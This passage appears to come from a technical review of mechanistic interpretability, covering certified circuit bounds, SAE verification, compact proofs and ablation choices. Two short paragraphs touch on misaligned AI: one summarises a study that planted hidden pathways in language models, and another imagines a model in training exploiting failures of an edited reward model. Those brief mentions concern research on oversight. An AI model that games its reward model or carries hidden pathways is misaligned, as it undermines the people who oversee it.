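This suggests that better descriptions would fix few of the failures, but the percentages are unreliable. When Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a more careful set, the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect, and the experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65. The hand labels support the same conclusion, with two to four times as many incoherent features as missed patterns. However, the experts saw only 20 activating examples per feature and could not try new texts, though one of them asked to. Some features that looked incoherent may follow a rule that a few well-chosen texts would have revealed.

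A feature can be poor even when its description is accurate. One expert found a feature that responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which activates a separate feature. Adding "except 'state'" to the description would remove that counterexample, but the exception would still be arbitrary.

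## Proving that a region contains no counterexample

To rule out a counterexample in a region, a tester needs a proof that the divergence stays within the tolerance on every input in that region. A failed search does not prove this, and neither does a percentile bound from random sampling.

### Bounds from above and below

Let $\delta^*$ be the largest divergence anywhere in a region $R$. An attack that finds an input with divergence $\underline{\delta}$ proves that $\delta^*$ is at least that large. A verifier, which is a program that limits a network's possible outputs without running it on each input, can prove that $\delta^*$ is at most some value $\overline{\delta}$. The truth lies between the two:

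$$\underline{\delta} \;\le\; \delta^* = \max_{x\in R} d(x) \;\le\; \overline{\delta}$$

If the lower bound exceeds the tolerance, the attack has found a counterexample. If the upper bound is within the tolerance, the claim holds throughout the region. If the tolerance falls between the two bounds, settling the question requires a stronger attack or a tighter proof. One-token attacks on SAEs, for example, can supply only the lower bound.

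Suppose a model reads a single number $x$, and the circuit keeps only the first of its two terms:

$$M(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + 0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad C(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$$

The claim allows a gap of up to 0.1 between the model's output and the circuit's. A tester who samples only inputs below 1 finds no gap, because $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ is zero there. Interval arithmetic, the simplest verification method, works with ranges instead of single numbers. If $x$ lies between 0 and 2, then $x-1$ lies between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the gap, $0.1\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, lies between 0 and 0.1. This calculation certifies the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range, but not for inputs outside it. At $x = 3$, the model outputs 3.2 and the circuit outputs 3, so the gap is 0.2 and the input is a counterexample.

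The calculation is exact only because the shared term cancels before the ranges are substituted. Bounding the model and the circuit separately gives output ranges of 0 to 2.1 and 0 to 2, which show only that the outputs differ by at most 2.1. This bound is true but useless, because it allows the model to output 2 while the circuit outputs 0.

The verifier can prove a tighter bound by splitting the region. If it cuts the range into 200 pieces of width 0.01, separate bounds prove that the gap is at most 0.11. But a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give $2^{3072}$ pieces. Better verifiers therefore track how both outputs depend on the shared input, and split the problem according to whether a particular ReLU is on or off.

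When a verifier can't determine whether a ReLU is on or off, it typically replaces it with a straight line and an error margin. For example, for inputs $u$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(u)$ equals $0.5u$ plus something between 0 and 0.5. The bound loosens as more units remain undecided. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

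### Certified circuits in small vision networks

Hadad, Katz and Bassan applied such a verifier to circuits in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network that reads an image once and outputs both sets of logits. An existing verifier can then bound the difference directly. The first guarantee is that

$$|M(z)_k - C(z)_k| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

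where $x$ is a given image, $k$ is its correct class, and the ablated parts of the circuit are set to zero. Each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others.

The second guarantee concerns the ablation. The circuit runs on the original image $x$, the full network runs on another image $z$, and the ablated parts take their values from the network's activations on $z$. The circuit passes if its output stays close to the network's output on $x$ for every $z$ in a region. This is resample ablation with infinitely many patch inputs, but in the experiments these all lie in a region around an image, so the guarantee doesn't cover activations from an unrelated image.

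To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing each component in turn, from the last layer to the first. They leave a component out if the smaller circuit still passes the test. The ordinary version tests the circuit on three images, usually of the same class, and the certified version tests it on the whole region around each image. The table gives average results for the first guarantee.

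| Network's task | Components | Size, ordinary | Held throughout the region | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Recognizing traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Recognizing digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

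All the certified circuits held, by construction. For the second guarantee, 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held. The certified search for this guarantee took between 3 and 90 minutes, while the ordinary method took less than half a second per circuit. The certified circuits for object recognition kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they simplified the network very little.

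The ordinary method is a weak comparison because it never tests an altered image during the search. Its failures show that three images are too few, but an attack on each candidate circuit might have caught many of the same failures with much less computation. An attack could not confirm that no failures remain. The verifier can, but it sometimes reaches its limit of 45 seconds per query without an answer, and the percentages leave out these cases, which make up 1 to 5 percent of the total.

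The results also depend heavily on the size of the region. For the digit network, 46 percent of the ordinary circuits held when each pixel could change by half as much as in the main test, and none held when it could change by five times as much. Over the same range, the certified circuits grew from 14.5 neurons to almost 29, which is most of the network. For the aircraft network, the certified circuits kept 7.9 of the 8 filters when the region was twice as wide. The full network always agrees with itself, so a search can certify a circuit over a large region by leaving almost nothing out. A certificate is therefore informative only when the size of the circuit is also known.

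The tolerances are also generous, allowing the correct class's logit to differ from the network's by up to 2 for digits and objects and up to 5 for traffic signs. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 2 divides the odds of the correct class by about 7, and a drop of 5 by about 150. A certified circuit may therefore still predict a different class from the network.

The ordinary circuits for the digit network look much better or much worse under other measures. Of these circuits, 73 percent held throughout the region when they only had to keep the predicted class ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, but only 6 percent did when all ten logits had to stay within 4 of the network's.

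Certification also identifies components that matter near the test images but not on the images themselves. In the main digit experiment, the certified circuits contained on average 4.1 neurons that were not in the ordinary circuits, and left out only 0.8 that were.

A certificate for a circuit does not always carry over to a larger circuit that contains it. For example, a network might read two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combine three components by exclusive or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component computes $x_2$ and the other two both compute $x_1$, so they cancel and the network outputs $x_2$. The first component alone matches the network, the first two together do not, and all three do. A search that removes one component at a time never gets from three to one, because removing any one of the three breaks the match.

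Hadad and colleagues prove that adding components to a circuit can't break it if the circuit has to satisfy both guarantees, the patch region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from the patch region is also an allowed replacement. Under these conditions, the one-at-a-time search ends with a circuit from which no more components can be removed, even several at once.

### Bounds for sparse autoencoders and transcoders

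Ladner and Althoff take the same approach to SAEs and transcoders in language models. An SAE at one layer passes at tolerance $\delta$ if

$$\|h - \text{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

which means that no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than $\delta$ for any activation vector $h$ in the region $H$. For a transcoder, the MLP layer's output takes the place of the first $h$. They measure this error as well as the stability of the top features, because stability alone doesn't make an SAE useful.

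They built a separate region for each layer. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with many senses in each, and generated paraphrases of the text before that word. Minor paraphrases replace one content word with a synonym, and medium ones replace every content word. For major ones, a language model rewrites the sentence. They ran the paraphrases through the model, recorded the activation vector at the chosen word, and drew the smallest box containing all the vectors for that sentence.

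The box can contain vectors that no paraphrase produces. If two paraphrases give the vectors (1, 5) and (2, 3), the box also contains (2, 5), which neither produces. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 coordinates, so the box contains an enormous number of combinations that may not correspond to any text. A paraphrase missing from the sample may also fall outside the box, so a certificate for the box doesn't necessarily cover every way of rewording the sentence.

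The attack moves the activation vector inside the box to displace as many of the 20 most active features as possible. The score is the number of features that appear in the top 20 both before and after the attack, divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists. If 10 of the 20 remain, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. The following scores are averages over layers.

| Model | SAE: minor | SAE: medium | SAE: major | Transcoder: minor | Transcoder: medium | Transcoder: major |
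|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 | – | – | – |

A score of 0.78 means 17 or 18 of the 20 features remain, and a score of 0.13 means fewer than five do. Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73 percent for minor paraphrases and 95 percent for major ones, but both come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the least stable in the table. A stronger attack could lower any of these scores. However, the attack changes activations rather than words, so an actual synonym may never displace that many features.

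The verifier searches for an upper bound on the reconstruction error, starting with an attempt to prove a limit of 100. It halves the limit after each success and doubles it after each failure, then narrows the range between a limit it proved and one it could not. A separate attack supplies the lower bound. Verification typically took 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, the median certified bound for the SAE was below 1. The bounds were larger in later layers, both in GPT-2 and in the other models. The errors that the attacks found also grew, so the verifier's looseness doesn't explain the increase. The gaps were generally larger for GPT-2's transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation and not just their own input.

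The SAE for the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B keeps the 32 highest-scoring of 131,072 features. In a large box, the verifier can't determine which 32 these will be, so the gap between the two bounds widens.

| Paraphrases | Features that may or may not be active | Median lower bound | Median upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| Medium | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Major | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

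With a tolerance of 0.5, the SAE would pass for minor paraphrases of a typical sentence, but the result would be undecided at the other two paraphrase levels. For major paraphrases, almost every feature is undecided, and the upper bound is ten times the lower bound.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 SAE for GPT-2 with a penalty on the range of errors it could make across a whole region. This cut the certified bound by about 90 percent and made the SAE harder to attack. It also reduced the average number of active features on the original sentences from 74 to 14.

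Despite the improvement, the bounds are still large after retraining. The median is about 50, although the box typically extends only 0.7 from its centre, and the bound is above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. Retraining also seems to make the SAE less accurate close to the original sentence. The median bound rose from 11 to 30 in boxes that extend only 0.01 in each direction, but fell from 320 to 95 in boxes that extend 0.1. Someone who uses the SAE only on ordinary text might reasonably prefer the original SAE.

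Retraining did little for the list of top features. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest possible score in the box. Only two or three of the 20 meet this condition. The other 17 or 18 may also always stay in the top 20, because the condition treats each of the other features as if it could reach its highest score independently of the rest.

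Ladner and Althoff attribute the result to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction on 21 percent of minor paraphrases. That is plausible, but the looseness of the rule probably also contributes.

### Proofs that use the explanation

The verifiers described so far require a list of the parts a circuit keeps, but not an explanation of what those parts do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such an explanation to shorten a proof that a network answers correctly on at least a certain share of all inputs. Running the network on every input gives the exact share but takes the longest. Proving that the share is at least zero takes no computation but is useless. A good explanation should allow a proof between these extremes, which gives a strong guarantee from a short calculation.

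The proof sets everything the explanation leaves out to its most damaging possible values, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. If the network would still answer correctly, the proof counts the input as correct, whatever the unexplained parts really do. Otherwise it counts the input as a failure, even if the network gets it right. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee weaker, but not false.

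The test used 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting points, that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92 percent. According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4.

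That ratio suggests which inputs are hard to cover in a proof. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the head gives 40 about 53 percent of its attention and the three 39s share the other 47 percent. The copying step then favours 40 only slightly, so a small contribution from another source could change the answer. One such source is the last number, which also affects the output without passing through the head. The explanation treats this effect as negligible, but the proof has to allow for the largest error it could cause.

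| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof uses a theorem that if a network of this type is correct on certain related inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the original input. The proof therefore takes about four million times less computation than running all 16.8 million inputs. The third proof also groups together all numbers well below the largest, which should get little attention if the explanation is correct, and assumes that every number in the group is as harmful to the result as the worst one.

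Taking the worst case for each part of a network separately can make a bound looser than necessary. Suppose two parts contribute $y$ and $-y$, where $y$ is 0 or 10. Their sum is always 0, but their separate worst cases are 0 and −10, which total −10. Separate bounds gave the gap of 2.1 in the earlier example in much the same way. The averaging step in the third proof avoids this by moving the average effect of $y$ from the second part to the first before taking the worst cases. In the experiment, this step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

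Some evidence suggests that better explanations give better guarantees. The explanation implies that the matrix controlling attention should contain a single pattern, which depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among the 151 networks, those whose matrices were closer to this pattern tended to have higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the guarantees.

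These guarantees concern accuracy, not the divergence between a network and a circuit. A guarantee of 70 percent doesn't mean that the explanation fails on the other 30 percent of inputs, because the proof itself may be weak, as it was before the averaging step. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### Comparing explanations by their proofs

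Compact proofs can also help decide between rival explanations of the same network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two permutations of five objects, such as two ways of shuffling five cards. Earlier researchers had proposed two different algorithms for such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed and used it to build an idealized version of each network. Their proof works as follows:

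1. It calculates how far the correct answer leads the others in the idealized network.
2. It bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealized network's.
3. If the lead is larger than the possible deviation, the real network must also give the correct answer.

The second step is to prove an upper bound on divergence, which a universal claim needs. The proof ran three times faster than checking all the inputs and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the trained networks. Using only the earlier explanations, Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee with less computation than checking every input. This favours the new explanation, although a better proof might get stronger guarantees from the old ones. For the other 55 percent of networks, either the new explanation is incomplete or the bounds are too loose.

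Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to the MLP layer of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier work had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but had checked the step between only by running every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

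Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer, and $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses. The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve, so the layer's error is the difference between the rectangles' total area and the true area.

This error can be bounded for all inputs at once. After separating out a linear part, Yip and colleagues show that the remaining curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so a rectangle of width $w$ centred on its neuron misses the area by at most $w^2/2$. For one frequency in their main network, neighbouring neurons are about 0.054 apart on average. If they were evenly spaced, there would be about 116 neurons and the total error would be at most 0.17, compared with a typical area of about 0.85. The actual spacing is uneven, so the bound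 is looser. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of parameters, because the calculation goes through the neurons rather than every pair of inputs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. A better explanation should give a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length, or the same guarantee from a shorter proof. The paper also describes getting useful guarantees for much larger models as an open problem.

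### Why proofs have not reached whole language models

The main obstacle is that worst-case errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern in a one-layer network, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. The problem gets much worse in deeper networks. GPT-2 small has twelve layers with two main steps each, so if every step could enlarge an error by 50 percent, the bound would grow by a factor of $1.5^{24}$, or about 17,000.

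Errors with no common pattern probably largely cancel in practice, but a proof can't rely on this without a reason. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical combined error instead of the worst one. That might scale better, but it would lose the guarantee about rare inputs.

Ladner and Althoff propose dividing the problem by layer. A verifier would check each layer on its own box, then prove that every output of one layer falls inside the box for the next. Their current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2, and larger boxes give weaker guarantees. When they widened a uniform box around each activation vector from 0.1 to 0.5 in each direction, the median certified bound for the original SAE rose from 320 to 51,200.

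For a narrow claim about text, a tester can sometimes avoid these problems by checking every input. For example, an IOI template with 100 possible names, ten places and eight objects would generate 792,000 sentences. Running GPT-2 small and the circuit on all of them with mean ablation would prove whether that template contains a counterexample.

Resample ablation makes this much harder. If each patch input can use any three names, with any place and object, there are about 61 trillion pairs. A proof that places and objects have almost no effect would leave fewer than 10 billion combinations of names to check. The published explanation seems to suggest this shortcut, but the object influences some of GPT-2 small's mistakes. The proof would have to allow for that influence, and the allowance might exceed the tolerance.

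## Deciding what a counterexample counts against

When a search finds an input on which a circuit and the network disagree, the mechanism claim or at least one of the other assumptions behind the predicted agreement is false. Those assumptions are that the ablation removed only what it was meant to remove, that any SAE or transcoder in the explanation matched the real activations, that the input was within the claim's scope, and that the network's own answer was stable enough for a fair comparison. The disagreement alone doesn't show which of these is false, a difficulty that philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem.

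### Five suspects

On the Tiffany sentence, the IOI circuit's third-ranked prediction was "Daniel", a name that occurs only in the patch input, so the ablation may have caused at least part of the divergence. A tester can check by running the same sentence with other replacement values. If the circuit fails with one patch input but passes with most others and with mean ablation, that patch input is probably the cause of the failure.

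Matched patch inputs, which change only what the task depends on, are a useful part of this check, since the IOI circuit did far better with them. But they can hide that a circuit is missing parts, because whatever the two inputs share still passes through the ablated parts. In a coding task from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), for example, both prompts of a pair contain the same variable name, so patching between them can't detect whether the circuit includes the part that copies the name.

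If the explanation uses a transcoder or an SAE, the tester can restore the layer's real output and rerun the circuit. If the divergence disappears, the transcoder or SAE caused it. For a claim about a single feature, the tester should also measure how far the network's activations moved, because checking that a probe still gives the same answer is only a coarse control. A different SAE may not contain the feature. *Position* cites experiments in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one for the same model.

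The tester checks whether the input falls within the scope that the researchers wrote down before the search. An input outside it doesn't refute the claim. If the researchers narrow the scope afterwards, they have made a new claim, which needs a test on new inputs.

The last alternative is that the model is fragile, as GPT-2 is when a minor paraphrase changes its prediction. A circuit that disagrees with the network on the same input has still failed, because it is supposed to reproduce the network's answer, however fragile. Fragility matters more when a tester compares an explanation before and after a rewording, which is fair only if the network's output and activations stayed the same. It also matters when the network's margin is narrow, and the tester should compare such inputs with others that have equally narrow margins. The IOI circuit still did poorly on errors in that comparison.

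If none of these explains the divergence, the mechanism claim is probably wrong. Better evidence comes from finding what the circuit lacks, as Zhang and colleagues did when they restored heads that carry information about the object.

### Six choices in every ablation

Researchers have studied the ablation more than the other things a counterexample might count against. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that every ablation experiment involves.

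| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | layers, heads, neurons or features |
| What to replace | a component's whole output, one connection, or a complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | zero, an average, activations from another input, or values from a run with random noise |
| Positions | every token, or only the tokens that the claim mentions |
| Direction | damage a normal run, or repair a run on a corrupted input |
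| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They then varied those choices for three published circuits.

The IOI circuit's usual score of 87 percent comes from mean ablation of whole heads at specific positions. But the published claim also specifies which heads feed which others. When Miller and colleagues cut the connections the claim leaves out, the score rose to nearly 150 percent, meaning the circuit's output favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model's does. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when ablating at every position than at specific ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit's output favoured the wrong name.

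The score was higher when the prompt mentioned the giver first. It also rose with the number of sentences in the reference average, probably because an average over a few sentences is still biased toward particular names. The score also depends on whether the circuit's logit differences are divided by the model's before or after averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 2.05/2.05, or 100 percent, while dividing first gives 90 and 500 percent, which average to 295 percent.

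Some scores for single sentences reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues, in their study of variance in circuit discovery, attribute such extremes to division by a tiny model effect and therefore recommend averaging before dividing. That is a good reason to ignore the extremes, but a few tiny denominators can't explain why scores for even the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points.

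For the docstring circuit, the original test patched whole heads at every position. The circuit gave the right argument on 58 percent of prompts, compared with 56 percent for the full model. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections instead, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Restricting it to the positions named in the claim lowered the score sharply, which suggests that other positions are also important to the circuit's performance.

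The third circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Under resample ablation it was never right, because the patch input always names an athlete from a different sport and pushes the model towards that answer. Ablating the whole model with averages gives about 33 percent accuracy, the same as guessing. The score of zero doesn't refute the original researchers, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

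### The ablation partly defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts without specifying an ablation. Their clearest evidence comes from tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the right circuit is known. One of these transformers computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". In that model, a connection from the input to an attention head matters only because it carries each character's position.

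Every input has the same positions, so resample ablation replaces the positional information a connection carries with an identical copy, and the circuit works without the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit needs the connection. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits with resample ablation but compared the results with a reference circuit based on zero ablation, and three search methods looked mediocre. When the reference circuit was also based on resample ablation and all three methods searched over connections, each method found the right circuit.

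In IOI, too, mean ablation tests only how the circuit chooses between the names, because averages over similar sentences already carry the information that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit also has to compute it. If a circuit passes under mean ablation but fails under zero ablation, the claim about choosing between names may still be correct. Counting how many ablations a circuit passes therefore doesn't settle whether the claim is correct, because some ablations test a different claim.

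### How much the ablation has mattered since

Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness under the two usual ablations and with replacement constants trained to match the model's output.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, published | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, published | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

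Resample ablation lowers the score of both published circuits but raises that of the docstring circuit from ACDC, so neither standard method is consistently harsher. Trained constants give every circuit a score close to 1, partly because the training favours the circuit. A failure that persists with trained constants is therefore hard to blame on unlucky replacement values. The published IOI circuit failed in this way, reproducing only 10.0 percent of the model's errors with trained constants, fewer than under either of the other two ablations.

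The choice of ablation can also determine whether a circuit works at all. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes docstring circuits built with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, the circuits in two models had zero accuracy, while one in a third model still reached 0.92. Other findings barely depend on the ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Removing certain heads made them return to ordinary addition every time, under each of three ablations. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) for finding the backup heads in the IOI circuit scored between 0.941 and 0.974, where 1 is perfect, under four kinds of replacement.

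Repeating the ablation can also give an unclear result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences, using prompts made of rarer or more common tokens. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range improved accuracy on that range by 0.016 to 0.029 more than on others. This difference nearly vanished under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so they attribute it to resampling.

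That conclusion is probably too strong. Zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, so there was little room for any difference to appear. Under mean ablation, the difference in the three largest models was between 0.05 and 0.07, larger than under resampling but noisier. A second ablation can rule out the first as a cause only if the circuit still works under the second.

Their results also confirm that it matters whether an ablation replaces connections or whole components. Keeping only the connections common to all conditions gave an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62. Keeping every outgoing connection of the same components raised this to between 0.51 and 0.99.

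### Failures that the ablation creates

An ablated network mixes activations from different sources, so it may contain a combination that no real input produces. Suppose two components have outputs $a$ and $b$ that are always either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. The unit outputs 0 on every real input. If the ablated network takes $a = 1$ from the original sentence and $b = 1$ from the patch input, the unit outputs 1, which may change the answer.

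*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs a similar case, in which a patched activation reverses a decision by activating a unit that no natural input activates. Moving the patched activation back into the natural range removes the effect. A tester can do the same with a counterexample, or look for units that are active in the ablated run but not on ordinary text.

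*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) tested this idea by planting hidden pathways in language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary behaviour. When interventions gave the expected answer, a test of downstream activity ranked those that relied on a planted pathway as more unusual than genuine successes 82 to 100 percent of the time, as long as the pathway caused unusual activity in single units. Interventions trained to succeed were especially likely to use the pathways, which accounted for most of their successes on a task about gender. An ablation can therefore make a wrong explanation pass a test, as well as make a right one fail.

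Another warning sign is a circuit that preserves the model's prediction less well when more components are kept. Oskin sometimes found this and attributes it to the ablation, which pushes the model far from its normal activations by an amount that has little to do with whether the chosen components are the right ones.

### Do worst cases matter?

Someone could accept that the mechanism claim is at fault and still regard the counterexample as unimportant. They might argue that explanations are meant to cover a network's ordinary use, that odd inputs activate other mechanisms, and that any finite explanation fails on some input.

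Whether the first premise holds depends on what the explanation is for. An average is enough to describe how a model usually completes a sentence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso have safety guarantees in mind, which must hold even on inputs that nobody sampled. They imagine researchers editing a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training, so that it better reflects human values. The model in training might then find situations where the edit fails. They admit that this scenario is speculative, but an input that occurs once in a million ordinary sentences can become common when an attacker searches for it or training rewards it.

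The second premise may well be true, and romantic gifts in IOI sentences may be an example. But it supports the objection only if the inputs are odd. A sentence in which Jacob gives someone a necklace belongs to the task's dataset, as do most of the inputs on which circuits have been found to fail so far. If components outside the circuit take over on such sentences, the circuit is an incomplete account of the task. The objection is stronger against attacks on sparse autoencoders that insert program code into a headline.

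The third premise is true of a claim with no tolerance for error, since a circuit leaves out parts of the network that have some effect. It is less obviously true of a claim with a reasonable tolerance and a limited scope. The greater-than circuit had no serious failure in a million matched pairs, and verifiers have certified circuits in small vision networks over whole regions of inputs. Even if a claim is bound to fail on some inputs, its users need to know which ones. Together, the premises are a good reason to claim less, but they don't justify giving up the search for counterexamples.

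### What one input can show

A more technical objection is that single inputs are uninformative in general. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit may happen to match the network on one sentence even though it computes a very different function. Adding connections can then bring the circuit closer to the network overall while moving it away on that sentence. In one example, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 on a verb agreement sentence, and larger circuits reached about 80. The model's effect on this sentence is tiny, which exaggerates the size of the increase but doesn't change its direction.

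Another of their cases shows the same thing without dividing one score by another. A circuit favoured the right verb form by 0.336 in probability on the sentence used to find it, close to the full model's 0.353. On a second sentence, the full model favoured the right form by 0.120, but the same circuit favoured the wrong one by 0.224.

This is a strong argument against trusting agreement on one input, since two different functions can share a value there. It applies less to disagreement, because functions that differ on even one input can't be the same. A single counterexample therefore still refutes a universal claim, provided the ablation is sound and the gap exceeds the tolerance.

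The argument does limit what else we can conclude from a counterexample. Suppose a network computes $x^2$ for inputs from 0 to 3, one circuit computes $x$, another computes $x^2 + 0.1$, and the tolerance is 0.05. The input $x = 1$ refutes only the second circuit, because the first is exactly right there and the second is off by 0.1. But at $x = 3$, the first circuit is off by 6 and the second is still off by 0.1. We therefore can't use one counterexample to judge how wrong a circuit is or which of two circuits is better. To do that, we need to test many inputs or search for the worst failure of each circuit.

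### Writing down the assumptions

Researchers can more easily tell which assumption a counterexample counts against if they listed their assumptions before the test. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) name three for activation-patching experiments: the circuit includes every pathway that matters, patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and the chosen measure captures the behaviour in question. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the features are the model's real units, that they don't divide into smaller ones, and that none are missing. A high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of these, because a patch can have the expected effect through a dormant pathway.

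Lin and Liu want these assumptions listed in a separate numbered section, with the evidence for each. For IOI, researchers would have to test whether the set of 26 heads is complete and whether patching activates parallel circuits.

They looked for such a section in ten papers and found none, though six papers discussed some assumptions. They also report a larger audit in which none of 30 papers had one, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have known whether the main text contained one. The smaller audit is better evidence, even though it relied on one coder and a hand-picked sample.

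Lin and Liu consider the objection that authors would fill the section with boilerplate. That seems likely if authors write the list after they have the results. A list written before the search is more useful because it prevents them from later choosing whatever is most convenient to blame for a counterexample.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose researchers claim that 26 heads, with a transcoder replacing the first MLP layer, reproduce GPT-2 small's choice between two names. The claim covers a single template filled with names, places and objects from a published list. The tolerance is a KL divergence of 1 under resample ablation, with any patch input from the same template.

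A search finds the sentence "Then, Laura and Tom went to the museum. Tom gave a violin to". If we count only the two names, the network gives "Laura" a probability of 95 percent and the circuit gives it 12 percent. The divergence is about 1.8, so the claim fails on this sentence. Each possible cause of the failure would produce a different pattern in the follow-up tests.

| Suspect | Follow-up test | Result expected if this suspect is to blame |
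|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Use 100 matched patch inputs, then mean ablation | The circuit picks Laura in nearly every run |
| Transcoder | Put the real MLP layer back | The divergence falls below 1 |
| Scope | Look up the sentence's words in the published list | "Violin" is missing |
| Fragile model | Reword the sentence, and test other sentences with the same margin | The network often switches to Tom, or the circuit fails just as often on the other sentences |
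| Mechanism claim | Restore components outside the circuit one at a time | One of them brings Laura back, here and in new sentences about violins |

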